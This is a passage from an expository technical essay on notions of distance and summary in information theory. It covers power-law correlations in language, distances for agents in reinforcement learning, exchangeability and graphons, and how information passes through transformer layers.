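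Lin and Tegmark prove that no Markov chain can produce a power law. If the chain mixes, the information at separation t falls as λ₂^(2t), where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue. It also falls exponentially if each character is a noisy reading of a hidden Markov chain. Trying to avoid this decay by including the last 1,000 characters in the chain's state would require over 10⁶⁰² parameters, even with a four-letter alphabet.

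A grammar can produce a power law. Start with one symbol, replace it with two new symbols whose probabilities depend on it, replace each of those in the same way, and continue. The final row of symbols is the text, and the history of replacements is its *parse tree*. Two symbols t places apart typically have their nearest common ancestor about log₂ t levels up, so the path between them through the tree has about 2 log₂ t edges. If each edge multiplies the correlation by θ, the correlation is

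θ^(2 log₂ t) = t^(2 log₂ θ),

which is a power of t. For θ = 0.8, two symbols 1,000 places apart have about 20 edges between them and a correlation of about 0.01. In the row of spins, it would be about 10⁻⁹⁷.

The decay is still exponential in the number of edges, as in the broadcasting trees discussed earlier, but it looks like a power law when one measures distance along the line instead of through the tree. The two distances can differ greatly for a particular pair of symbols. For example, the last symbol of the text's first half is next to the first symbol of its second half, but their only common ancestor is the root.

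This argument probably doesn't explain real sentences. Nakaishi, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures*, tested it on parse trees for about a million sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Mutual information fell as a power law even when they measured distance through the tree, but the argument requires it to fall exponentially there. English trees also branch mostly to the right, so the number of words between two positions grew only as the 0.72 power of their distance in the tree, not exponentially. Phrases in different parts of a tree also depended on each other more than a simple grammar allows. Wikipedia sentences and a Japanese corpus gave similar results.

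The argument might still work for paragraphs and chapters, but Nakaishi and colleagues say that existing collections of texts annotated for discourse structure are too small to test this. They also fitted a simple grammar to the newspaper sentences and found that its trees were too small to reach the exponential decay that Lin and Tegmark's proof guarantees at large distances. A power law in short sequences, such as birdsong, is therefore weak evidence of a hidden hierarchy.

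A power law also does not show that language is at a critical point, like a magnet at its critical temperature. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) generated text from an artificial grammar at different sampling temperatures, which control how random each choice of symbol is. The information between symbols stayed close to a power law over a broad range of temperatures.

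### Information between blocks of text

*L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) compared single tokens and also measured how much information the first half of a passage provides about the second half. It used a language model to compute the probability of the second half with and without the first half as context. In old books and Wikipedia articles, this information grew as a power of the passage's length, over thousands of tokens.

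The information shared between two halves of a text scales differently from information between single tokens because it counts each shared fact only once. In an example from Chen and colleagues, every token in a text is the same randomly chosen word. Any two tokens share all their information at any distance, but the two halves share no more than a single pair does, however long the text is. By contrast, if someone writes down 1,000 random digits and then copies them, each digit shares information only with the digit exactly 1,000 places away, yet the two halves share about 3,322 bits. Chen and colleagues also constructed two families of Gaussian variables with the same power-law decay between pairs. The information between halves grows as a power of length in one family, but only as the logarithm of length in the other, as it does in one-dimensional critical systems.

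Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, extended these measurements to much longer texts, using 500 books, 500 long scientific documents and four language models. The information between adjacent windows grew as a power of length, with exponents of 0.60 to 0.66 for books and 0.56 to 0.63 for scientific documents. Lufkin and colleagues put the exponents of Chen and colleagues at roughly 0.57 to 0.76. All these figures depend on how well the language models predict text. Chen and colleagues think their own exponents are probably too low, because models miss some long-distance connections.

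With an exponent of 0.63, windows ten times as long share 4.3 times as much information. A summary of the first window that is adequate for predicting the second must carry all of that information, so no fixed size is enough for windows of every length. The summary can still shrink as a fraction of the text, which supports the claim that summaries are small. Chen and colleagues draw a similar conclusion for language models, whose memory of earlier text must grow at least as fast as the shared information. They compared a transformer, whose memory grows with each token, with a Mamba model of similar size, whose memory is fixed. The two predicted the early parts of book passages about equally well, but the transformer predicted the later parts better.

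The windows in these measurements are adjacent, so some of the information they share is local. Lufkin and colleagues also measured how much the prediction of the next 32 tokens improves when the preceding context doubles in length. The improvement shrank by only about 17% to 23% with each doubling, and they found no distance at which prediction stopped improving. Scheibner and colleagues found that prediction of web text was still improving at around 10,000 characters of context, though prediction of poems seemed to level off.

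Even the last 10,000 characters of prose are not enough for a Markov blanket, as a single spin is in the row of spins, because earlier text still helps predict what comes next. Going further back through prose therefore does not cross a series of small blankets, and there is no obvious scale at which to stop. In computer code, by contrast, each doubling of the context improved prediction by about the same amount up to roughly 1,000 bytes and by less after that, while in formal proofs the improvement per doubling peaked at a few hundred bytes.

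Distant text may help a reader predict what comes next because something stays the same throughout a document, such as its subject or style, and the reader estimates it more accurately as the text goes on. Scheibner and colleagues discuss this possibility. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) derives the slow improvement in prediction from uncertainty about the text's grammar, assuming that someone who already knew the grammar would gain little from more distant text. The grammar would then play the same role as temperature in the row of spins.

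Constant subject and style probably don't explain all the information shared with distant text, because the order of that text matters too. Lufkin and colleagues cut the earlier text into chunks of 24, 240 or 2,400 tokens and shuffled all but the chunk nearest the text to be predicted. Shuffling reduced the shared information, more so with shorter chunks, even though the words stayed the same. Some of the loss may occur because the models were trained on little shuffled text.

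### When the record belongs to an agent

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions to reach a goal, such as a warehouse robot or a language model that writes and runs code. Agents can deliberately connect distant moments. For example, a coding agent might choose a date format at step 10 and save the decision in a file, then read the file at step 5,000 and use that format. These steps are 4,990 steps apart, but they are one hop apart in a graph that links each file entry to every later reading of it. Consecutive steps, such as 10 and 11, may be almost unrelated if the agent is alternating between two jobs.

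A blanket between an agent's past and future must therefore include everything that can still carry information forward, not just the last few lines of its log. This includes the agent's memory, files and plans, and anything in the outside world that its earlier actions changed.

Learning causes a different problem. *Mutual Information Scaling and Expressive Power of Sequence Models* (2019) assumes that a process is *stationary*, meaning that its statistics don't change over time, so that the mutual information between two moments depends only on the time between them. An agent that learns violates this assumption. If it switches between two tasks with probability 0.01 per step at first and 0.1 later, the correlation between moments 20 steps apart falls from 0.67 to 0.01, so the same 20 steps count as a much greater separation later in the record.

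One way to define distance for an agent is to compare where it is likely to go. The *successor representation* gives the expected number of future visits to each state, counting a visit t steps ahead as γᵗ of a visit, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1:

M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹.

Each row of M describes the future from one starting state. In the two-state chain, the starting state accounts for 92% of the discounted visits if the discount γ is 0.9, but only 52% if γ is 0.999. Setting the discount is therefore another way to choose a horizon.

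For the molecule with four shapes and γ = 0.9, the rows for A1 and A2 are 2.2 apart in straight-line distance, while those for A1 and B1 are 8.6 apart. The successor representation groups the shapes by letter because it gives a mode with eigenvalue λ a weight of 1/(1 − γλ), which is largest for slow modes. It resembles diffusion distance, but combines all future times instead of using one. For an agent, P depends on its *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions, so changing the policy changes the distances.

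### Distances that depend on direction

The distance between two rows of M is the same in both directions, but travel time often isn't. A robot might drop from a ledge in one step and need 20 steps to return by a ramp. A *quasimetric* can represent this difference because it doesn't have to be symmetric, though it still satisfies the triangle inequality. Effective distance in an epidemic is also a quasimetric.

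Travel time can mean the time an agent usually takes or the shortest time possible. A robot that wanders at random from the closed end of a corridor takes an average of 100 steps to reach a door 10 steps away, and 10,000 to reach a door 100 steps away. Contrastive learning trains a network to distinguish related pairs of states from unrelated ones. According to *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier methods based on contrastive learning can recover distances for the recorded behaviour, but not the shortest possible distances.

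*Quasimetric reinforcement learning* is meant to learn the shortest distances between states. As *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning* (2025) describes it, the method sets the distance for each recorded step to 1 and pushes all other pairs of states as far apart as the triangle inequality allows. If one recording contains a step from A to B and another contains a step from B to C, the distance from A to C cannot exceed 2, even though no recording contains the whole trip. But if no recorded steps lead from C back to A, nothing limits that distance. The method therefore can't distinguish a return trip that is impossible from one that nobody has tried.

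Random outcomes can also make recorded distances misleading. If pushing a jammed door opens it one time in a hundred, a single recorded success would put the far side one step away, although getting there takes 100 attempts on average. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) introduces a method that can learn the best policies from recordings even when outcomes are random. The method beat earlier ones on a standard set of tasks, particularly on long tasks that required combining parts of different recordings.

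### Distances that depend on reward

*Bisimulation metrics* ignore travel time and compare what happens after each state. *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a version for a fixed policy:

d(i,j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| + γ W(Pᵢ, Pⱼ).

Rᵢ is the expected reward in state i, and Pᵢ is the distribution of the next state. W is the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. W uses d to measure how far probability moves, so the definition of d is circular, but only one d satisfies it. One can find it by setting d to zero for every pair and applying the formula repeatedly.

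Suppose a warehouse has two identical storerooms 200 steps apart, and a robot receives the same rewards whichever one it starts from. The bisimulation distance between the storerooms is zero. Now suppose two neighbouring corridors each lead, after five steps, to a different room. One room gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives none. With γ = 0.9, the rooms are 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 apart and the corridor entrances are 10 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 5.9 apart, even if a robot can move from one entrance to the other in one step.

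Bisimulation distance is useful for training because it lets an agent ignore differences that don't affect its task. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) describes the usual approach, which is to train a network to turn observations into vectors whose distances from each other match the bisimulation distances. A robot could then treat two camera images alike if they differ only in what is showing on a television in the background.

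But a bisimulation metric depends on the rewards, which someone has to choose. Robots that clean and robots that fetch parcels would get different distances for the same building. If the rewards are zero everywhere, all the distances are zero. The same problem arises in *Public Static*, where the questions can be chosen freely.

In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) identify two further faults in the usual metric. It defines the difference in reward imprecisely, so it fails to distinguish some situations, and it relies on preset weights for rewards and next states. They propose comparing state-action pairs, with weights that adapt during training.

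The weight on next states, γ, matters most for deciding which states are close. Doubling the weight on rewards doubles every distance, so their order stays the same, but changing γ can reverse it. For example, if one pair of states differs by a reward of 1 now and another by a reward of 2 three steps later, the second pair is further apart when γ is 0.9 (1.46 against 1) and closer together when γ is 0.7 (0.69 against 1).

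The shortest travel time is probably the easiest of these distances for observers to agree on, because it depends on the environment and the available actions but not on habits or rewards. However, it does not measure how well an agent's current location predicts its later one. If a robot can jump to any of 100 rooms in one step and always picks one at random, every room is one step from every other, but knowing which room it is in now doesn't help predict the next one.

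## Exchangeable samples as a substitute for distance

Hops, correlations and travel times all separate the near parts of a system from the far ones, but some data have no near or far parts. If someone flips a bent coin 1,000 times, the order of the results gives no further information about the coin once we know how many were heads. A sequence like this is *exchangeable*, which means that reordering its variables leaves their joint probability unchanged. In exchangeable data, we can judge a summary by whether it can be recovered from any large sample, instead of whether it can be recovered from far away.

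### De Finetti's theorem and the coin of unknown bias

nLab's *de Finetti's theorem* explains that when nobody knows a coin's bias, its flips are exchangeable but not independent. Each flip is evidence about the bias, and therefore about the other flips.

Let θ be the probability of heads, and suppose that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. The probability of one particular sequence with h heads and t tails is then

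∫ θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ dθ = h! t! / (h + t + 1)!,

a formula that *Learning Source Structure* (2026) uses as a benchmark for trained transformers. It depends only on the two counts. HHT, HTH and THH each have probability 1/12.

Bruno de Finetti proved the converse around 1930. Any infinite exchangeable sequence of heads and tails has the same probabilities as a two-stage process, in which someone first draws θ from some distribution μ and then makes independent flips with that bias:

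P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θʰ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ dμ(θ).

*A Third Information-Theoretic Approach to Finite de Finetti Theorems* (2023) notes that only one μ fits a given sequence. The theorem also covers variables with more than two values, with a probability distribution in place of θ. It derives a latent variable from a symmetry alone, and this variable doesn't have to be a hidden cause, because θ is also the long-run fraction of heads.

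For the coin with a uniform prior, the probability that two flips are both heads is ∫θ² dθ = 1/3. Their covariance is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 and each has variance 1/4, so their correlation is 1/3. This is true of any two flips, whether they are flips 1 and 2 or flips 1 and 1,000,000. The log distance is 1.10 between every pair, so no flip is further away than any other.

No finite set of flips is an exact Markov blanket either. Once we have seen n flips, any two others still have a correlation of 1/(n + 3), or about 0.01 after 100 flips. That is negligible for two single flips, but two further groups of a million flips each would still share about 6 bits of information, because each group determines θ far more precisely than the first 100 flips did.

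### How much of the bias a sample reveals

The bias meets the mediation condition for a natural latent exactly, since the flips are independent given θ. For redundancy, we need to recover θ from part of the data. The fraction of heads in n flips estimates θ with a standard error of

√(θ(1 − θ)/n),

which is largest for a fair coin. With 100 flips it is at most 0.05, whichever 100 we choose. Leaving one flip out of 100 loses only about 0.007 bits about θ, so the bias easily passes the weak redundancy test.

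A single flip, however, provides only 0.28 bits and reduces the standard deviation of our estimate from 0.29 to 0.24. So the coin's bias, like the bias of a die, fails the strong test if the parts are single flips. A numerical test in *calculating natural latents via resampling* shows a similar gap for normally distributed variables, where the known latent had an error of 0.03 bits under weak redundancy and 2.14 bits under strong redundancy.

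Grouping the flips into large batches, as with the die, helps only to a limited extent. A batch of 500 flips gives about 3.9 bits of information about the exact value of θ, and a second batch of 500 adds about 0.5. Making the batches larger doesn't shrink this half bit, because doubling a large sample always divides the standard error by √2.

The error does vanish as the sample grows if we ask only for coarser information about the bias. Uncertainty about whether the coin favours heads or tails falls from one bit before any flips to 0.81 bits after one flip, 0.13 after 100 and 0.013 after 10,000. Strictly, the natural latent over two batches is a rounded version of the bias, and the size of the batches limits how finely we can round it. Sample size plays part of the role here that distance plays in a row of spins.

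### Finite sequences

De Finetti's theorem can fail for a finite sequence. For example, if an urn holds one red and one black ball and both are drawn, red-black and black-red are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable, but their colors never match. Two independent draws that each have probability θ of being red match with probability θ² + (1 − θ)². This is at least 1/2 for every θ, so no mixture of such draws can reproduce the urn.

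The theorem holds approximately for a small sample from a long exchangeable sequence. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved in 1980 that for the first k of n exchangeable variables, some mixture of independent sequences gives every event nearly the right probability. The error is at most

k(k − 1)/(2n)

in general, and at most ck/n if each variable has only c possible values.

The first bound comes from comparing two ways of drawing slips of paper. Suppose we write the n values on slips and draw k of them. If we return each slip before drawing the next, the draws are independent given what is on the slips. If we don't, they have the same distribution as the first k values of the original sequence. The two procedures differ only if the first draws some slip twice, which has probability at most k(k − 1)/(2n).

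For 100 yes-or-no answers from a population of 10,000, the general bound is a nearly useless 0.495, while the second bound is 0.02. *Finite and infinite weighted exchangeable sequences* (2023) confirms that both rates, k²/n and k/n, are the best possible. For an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls, the error grows roughly in proportion to the fraction drawn, according to *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (2025). Poll answers are therefore close to independent coin flips when the poll samples 1% of a city, but not when it samples half a village.

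Natural latents can exist even where de Finetti's theorem fails. Suppose a pack of 26 red and 26 black cards is shuffled and cut into two halves, and only the colours are recorded. The number of red cards in the top half determines the number in the bottom half, and given that number, the orders of the two halves are independent. The red count is therefore an exact natural latent over the halves, with an entropy of about 2.9 bits. But it depends on the cut, whereas the coin's bias is the same for any two batches.

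### Graphons: exchangeable networks

Relabelling the nodes of a network is the natural counterpart of reordering coin flips. A random network is *jointly exchangeable* if relabelling its nodes doesn't change the probability of any pattern of links. Around 1980, David Aldous and Douglas Hoover independently proved the theorem that takes the place of de Finetti's for these networks. Orbanz and Roy (2013) explain it in *Bayesian Models of Graphs, Arrays and Other Exchangeable Random Structures*.

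By the Aldous–Hoover theorem, we can generate any infinite exchangeable network in three steps. We draw a function W(x,y), called a *graphon*, whose values are probabilities. We give each node i a random position Uᵢ between 0 and 1. Then we link i and j with probability W(Uᵢ,Uⱼ), independently for each pair. If W has one value when x and y are in the same half of the interval and another when they are not, the network is a stochastic block model with two equal groups. In an example from Orbanz and Roy, W(x,y) is the smaller of x and y, so nodes near 1 have many links and nodes near 0 have almost none.

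The graphon W plays the role of the coin's bias. If we record only the friendships within each of two separate sets of 1,000 people, the two records are independent given W, and each gives an estimate of W. A person's own position Uᵢ affects only one of the records, so the summary does not include it. Rearranging the interval can make W look very different without changing the distribution of the network, so we can recover W only up to such a rearrangement.

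Orbanz and Roy also present a result about the size of such summaries. For any k, the nodes of any network can be divided into k groups so that the average link densities between groups approximate the whole network with an error of at most 2/√(log k). The error is the largest mistake in the number of links between any two sets of nodes, as a share of all pairs of nodes. The bound doesn't depend on the network's size, but guaranteeing an error of 0.1 takes more than 10¹²⁰ groups, so the bound explains little about networks of realistic size.

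### Why exchangeable nodes give the wrong networks

Let p be the average value of W. A network of n people then has about p × n(n − 1)/2 friendships. If 1,000 people have 100 friends each, p is about 0.1, and a million people from the same source would have about 100,000 friends each. If p = 0, there are no friendships. Unlike real social networks, an infinite exchangeable network must therefore be either empty or *dense*, with links in proportion to the square of the number of nodes.

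Dense networks also have few nodes that are far apart. If every pair among 1,000 people is linked with probability 0.1, two people have ten friends in common on average, and nearly everyone is within two hops of everyone else.

One repair is to divide every link probability by n, as in the block model with the detection threshold (a − b)² > 2(a + b). This makes each network sparse and keeps its nodes exchangeable, but removing a node from a network of n nodes doesn't give a typical network of n − 1 nodes. Redundancy can also fail, because below the threshold no part of the network reveals the groups.

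Caron and Fox (2014), in *Sparse graphs using exchangeable random measures*, change what gets reordered. They place the nodes along an endless line and give each a sociability w. Two nodes have a link with probability

1 − exp(−2wᵢwⱼ),

which has the same form as the multiscale model of Garuccio and colleagues. Exchangeability now means that we can cut the line into equal stretches and shuffle the stretches. The network grows as we look at more of the line. If every stretch contains infinitely many nodes with tiny sociabilities, most of them have no links yet and don't count as part of the network. New nodes then keep appearing fast enough for the network to be sparse, and some versions also give the number of links per node a power law.

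Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2016), in *Edge-exchangeable graphs and sparsity*, reorder the links instead. In a company's email network, for example, each email is a link between a sender and a recipient. In the simplest version, every pair of people has a fixed probability of producing the next email, and people join the network when they first send or receive one. The order of the emails doesn't affect their probability, and pairs that rarely write to each other keep bringing in new people, so sparse networks are possible. The same pair can appear many times. If we record only whether two people have ever exchanged an email, the network is no longer exchangeable in this sense, though it can still be sparse.

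| What we may reorder | What stays fixed behind the data | Size of a large network |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | Graphon | Links grow as n², or there are none |
| Stretches of a line | Distribution of sociabilities | Links can grow more slowly than n² |
| Links in order of arrival | Probability of each pair | Links can grow more slowly than n² |

These models suit different data. *A Nonparametric Bayesian Model for Sparse Dynamic Multigraphs* (2019) points out that models like Caron and Fox's add no new links between nodes already observed, so they are a poor choice for predicting future emails.

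Orbanz and Roy see a more basic conflict, because a node's location matters in most networks, and if location is informative the nodes are not exchangeable. They consider a weaker symmetry called *involution invariance*. Under this symmetry, someone who repeatedly moves from a node to a random neighbour should expect the same kind of surroundings after each move. This fits networks well, but they suspect that it permits too many models to be useful for statistics. It also relies on neighbours, and therefore on the hop distance that exchangeability was supposed to replace.

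### Choosing the samples and the reorderings

Exchangeability removes the need to define "far away", but the analyst still has to decide what counts as one sample and which reorderings leave the probabilities unchanged. In the row of spins with unknown temperature, three ups followed by three downs has probability 0.034, while three ups alternating with three downs has probability 0.0006. An analyst who treated these spins as exchangeable would keep only the number of ups and lose the information about temperature in their order.

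The right symmetry for this row is *Markov exchangeability*, which requires only that two sequences have equal probability if they start in the same state and make each kind of transition the same number of times. Diaconis and Freedman showed that such a process is a mixture of Markov chains, provided it keeps returning to the states it visits. The latent variable is then the table of transition probabilities, from which the temperature can be inferred here.

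Orbanz and Roy describe how the latent variable becomes more specific as more transformations leave the probabilities unchanged. If any reordering leaves the probabilities unchanged, the latent is a whole probability distribution. If rotating the list of values, treated as a vector, also leaves the probabilities unchanged, the values must come from a bell curve centred on zero, and only its width is unknown. If no reordering is assumed to leave the probabilities unchanged, the latent can be the entire dataset. The choice of symmetry therefore determines much of what the summary will contain, as the choice of the nearby set did in Wentworth's first definition.

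When documents are grouped by author, we need to choose which reorderings to allow. Suppose a collection is equally likely to come from British or American writers. In a British collection 90% of authors write "colour", and in an American one 10% do. The rest write "color", and each author always uses the same spelling. We can reorder the authors, or the documents within each author, without changing the collection's probability. But if two authors with several documents each use different spellings, swapping one document between them produces an impossible collection, because each author would then have used both spellings. Statisticians call data like this *partially exchangeable*.

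The spelling has a correlation of 1 between documents by the same author and 0.64 between documents by different authors, so the documents have a notion of distance again, with two values, near and far. The natural latent depends on which distance we use. If we split each of 100 authors' documents between two piles, the latent is about 48 bits, the list of which author uses which spelling. If we put 50 authors in each pile instead, the latent is one bit, the country. Both latents are legitimate but suit different questions, and without the authors' names we couldn't tell from the collection that there were two ways to split it.

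The choice of unit matters even within a single document. Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) observe in *Deep de Finetti* that text is not exchangeable in its syntax, but that exchangeability is a reasonable first assumption about its topics. They compared language models with a topic model that ignores word order and found that the language models' internal representations encode the topics in both artificial data and real documents. The assumption is only approximate for whole texts, since Lufkin and colleagues found that shuffling chunks of earlier text made that text less useful for predicting what follows.

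### Do language models treat exchangeable data as exchangeable?

A transformer reads its input in order, so its predictions about coin flips can depend on the order of the flips. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of exchangeability called the *martingale property*. Given the data so far, the prediction for the next observation should equal the prediction for any later one. With a uniform prior and two heads in three flips, the next flip is heads with probability 3/5. For the flip after that, averaging over the two possible results of the next flip gives 3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6 = 3/5.

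Falck and colleagues gave models such as Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a list of 50 coin flips and let them continue it. Over 25 further flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 flips, more of them drifted out of that range. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, all the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on invented patient records that listed a symptom and a disease. The researchers concluded that the models' learning from examples is not Bayesian.

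Long continuations are a harsh test because small faults accumulate. A model that has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step will do so at some point in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step ones. Passing the test doesn't prove exchangeability, because the property it checks is necessary but not sufficient.

Later work gives a more favourable picture of single predictions. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models broadly update as Bayesians should, and that most of their errors came from poor initial expectations about the coin. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accepted that reordering examples changes a model's predictions, and asked how much worse this makes them. They proved that the average loss from using one ordering equals the loss of the prediction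 averaged over all orderings, plus a penalty for not averaging. When they mixed 1% random guessing into the predictions of two Qwen2.5 models, the models lost only 0.020 and 0.011 bits per prediction after 256 flips, compared with an ideal Bayesian.

Order can still matter when the loss is small. Another of their results shows that a loss of 0.020 bits allows the probabilities from two orderings to differ by as much as 0.17 in a typical case. A difference that large could be harmless for predicting flips but serious for a decision with a sharp cut-off.

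Larger models are not reliably better. In *BayesBench* (2026), models received 100 coin flips one at a time. Small models often kept their predictions too close to 50%, while larger models often became overconfident and moved theirs towards 0 or 100%.

When coin flips are exchangeable, only the numbers of heads and tails matter, so a list of 64 results and its totals should have the same effect on a prediction. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two in nine open-weight models in *Same Answer, Different Future*. They then showed the models new flips and used the change in prediction to work out how many observations the original evidence was worth. The list was worth between 20 and 53 observations and the totals between 9 and 151, when both should have been worth 64. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models first wrote out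 the counts in a reasoning step, both forms were worth 58 to 67 observations.

The models in Li and colleagues' study could thus give the right bias without tracking how much evidence supported it. This matters if we hope that different learners share a summary, because two observers who agree on a coin's bias now may disagree after seeing the same further flips.

Training on suitable data can teach a model when order matters. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes a test of models fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. For each prediction, the earlier trials were randomly reordered 50 times. In a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects, the trials are independent, and reordering them barely changed the predictions. In a task about choosing between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, each offer depended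 on the person's previous answer. Reordering these trials did change the predictions, as it should, because the experiment could never have produced the shuffled records.

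## Layer depth and token position in transformers

Every activation in a transformer already has a layer and a token position, so we could measure the distance between two activations by counting the layers or tokens between them. Both measures give a clear order, as clock time does. But layers can pass information on without losing any, and a token can directly affect any later token, however many lie between them.

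### How information moves through the network

Each layer of a transformer updates the token vectors in two steps. *Attention* lets a position collect information from other positions. The layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for each position. The better a position's query matches another position's key, the more of that position's value it receives. In the language models discussed here, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. A *feed-forward layer* then transforms the vector at each position separately.

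Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the update as

a = Attention(Norm(h⁽ˡ⁾))

m = FeedForward(Norm(h⁽ˡ⁾ + a))

h⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁾ + a + m,

where h⁽ˡ⁾ stands for the vectors entering layer l and Norm rescales them. In short, h⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁾ + f(h⁽ˡ⁾), so a layer adds to the vectors instead of replacing them. The running total at each position is the *residual stream*, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, analyse transformers in terms of it. The original token vector remains one of the terms in the total. Unless some layer adds a vector that cancels it, the last layer can read it almost as directly as the first.

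### Blankets between layers and between tokens

The vectors at all token positions in one layer together form a Markov blanket between the earlier and later layers, because later layers receive no other input. In Llama-3.1-8B, each vector contains 4,096 numbers, so the blanket for a 1,000-token text contains 4.1 million. A single position's vector doesn't form a blanket, because later layers at that position can still receive information from other positions.

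Blankets are more complicated in DenseNets, a family of image networks in which a layer can take input directly from several earlier layers. A blanket has to include every earlier output that some later layer still uses.

Separating earlier tokens from later ones requires a larger blanket. Suppose Llama-3.1-8B has processed 1,000 tokens and is generating more. At each layer, a new position uses the keys and values that the old positions produced at that layer, so the blanket must include the keys and values from all 32 layers. These come to 65,536 numbers per token, or about 66 million for the 1,000 tokens. The blanket must also include the first new token, because it depends on the output at the last old position.

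Those 66 million numbers contain much less information than their quantity suggests, because the model computes them all from the text. Each token is one of roughly 128,000 possibilities, so 17 bits are enough to identify it, and a list of the 1,000 tokens takes about 17,000 bits. That list can replace the keys and values in the blanket, but anyone using it has to repeat the computation.

### Layers that lose nothing

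Since the layers are nested blankets, the Telephone Theorem applies to them. In the clerks' chain, information faded because clerks made random mistakes. A transformer's layers normally involve no randomness, so information can disappear only if different prompts produce the same vectors. Attention and normalization can both turn different vectors into the same one. But *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that, with probability 1, any two different prompts up to the model's maximum length give different vectors at the last position of the final layer.

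The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' vectors as a function of the network's parameters. With the usual smooth components, this function is *real-analytic*, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. A single setting of the parameters that gives the two prompts different vectors rules out the first possibility. If their last tokens differ, for example, switching off everything except the token vectors provides such a setting. Randomly chosen initial parameters then lie outside the zero set with probability 1. Training preserves this, because a step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of parameters but can't flatten it onto a set with no volume.

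If X is the prompt and every layer is one-to-one, then

I(X; h⁽ˡ⁾) = H(X) for every layer l.

All the information in the prompt survives to the last layer, including the punctuation. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't select anything that could serve as an abstraction.

Nikolaou and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two with the same vector in any of six models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the last. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the vectors at one layer. At each position, it tries possible tokens until one reproduces the observed vector. It recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small exactly, in 28 seconds on average. The algorithm needs the vectors at every position, and finding an efficient method that uses only the last one remains an open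 problem.

The result concerns prompts rather than arbitrary vectors. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) likewise states that typical language models aren't invertible in the strict mathematical sense but are invertible on the inputs they receive.

The proof also assumes numbers with unlimited digits. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values, while there are about 2¹⁷ⁿ possible prompts of n tokens. Beyond about 3,860 tokens, there are more possible prompts than vectors, so some prompts must share a last-position vector. Llama-3.1-8B accepts prompts far longer than this, up to about 128,000 tokens. Nearly all possible prompts of such lengths are gibberish, however, so two real texts might still never share a vector.

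### An earlier dispute about lost information

Researchers had already met this problem in simpler networks. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) reviews a debate that began when Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured how much information each layer of a classifier had about its input during training. The layers seemed to spend a short phase learning the correct answers, then a long phase discarding information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby linked this compression to good performance on new data. Saxe and colleagues then found no compression in networks with ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

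*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) explained why the measurements were misleading. In a deterministic network with strictly increasing activation functions, the true information is infinite for continuous inputs and practically always constant for discrete ones. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had used 4,096 inputs, so the true value was 12 bits throughout training. They had estimated it by sorting activations into bins, and such estimates approach 12 bits as the bins shrink. The apparent loss occurred because the activations for inputs of the same class moved closer together and fell into the same bins.

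Estimates of information can depend heavily on the bins. Suppose a layer turns four equally likely inputs into 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. With bins 0.5 wide, the first two values share a bin and so do the last two, so the estimate is 1 bit. If the next layer multiplies everything by ten, all four values fall into different bins and the estimate rises to 2 bits. A layer can't create information about the input, but Geiger points out that estimates of that information can still increase from one layer to the next.

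### Three ways to make information fade

Goldfeld and colleagues trained image classifiers with random noise at every hidden neuron, which turns the layers into a Markov chain where some information can actually be lost from one layer to the next. On a test of handwritten digits, the classifier made 50 errors on average without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and 2,200 with 0.5. Whoever adds the noise has to choose how strong it is and whether it is equally strong in every direction. That choice is in effect a choice of distance, because it determines which vectors an observer can tell apart.

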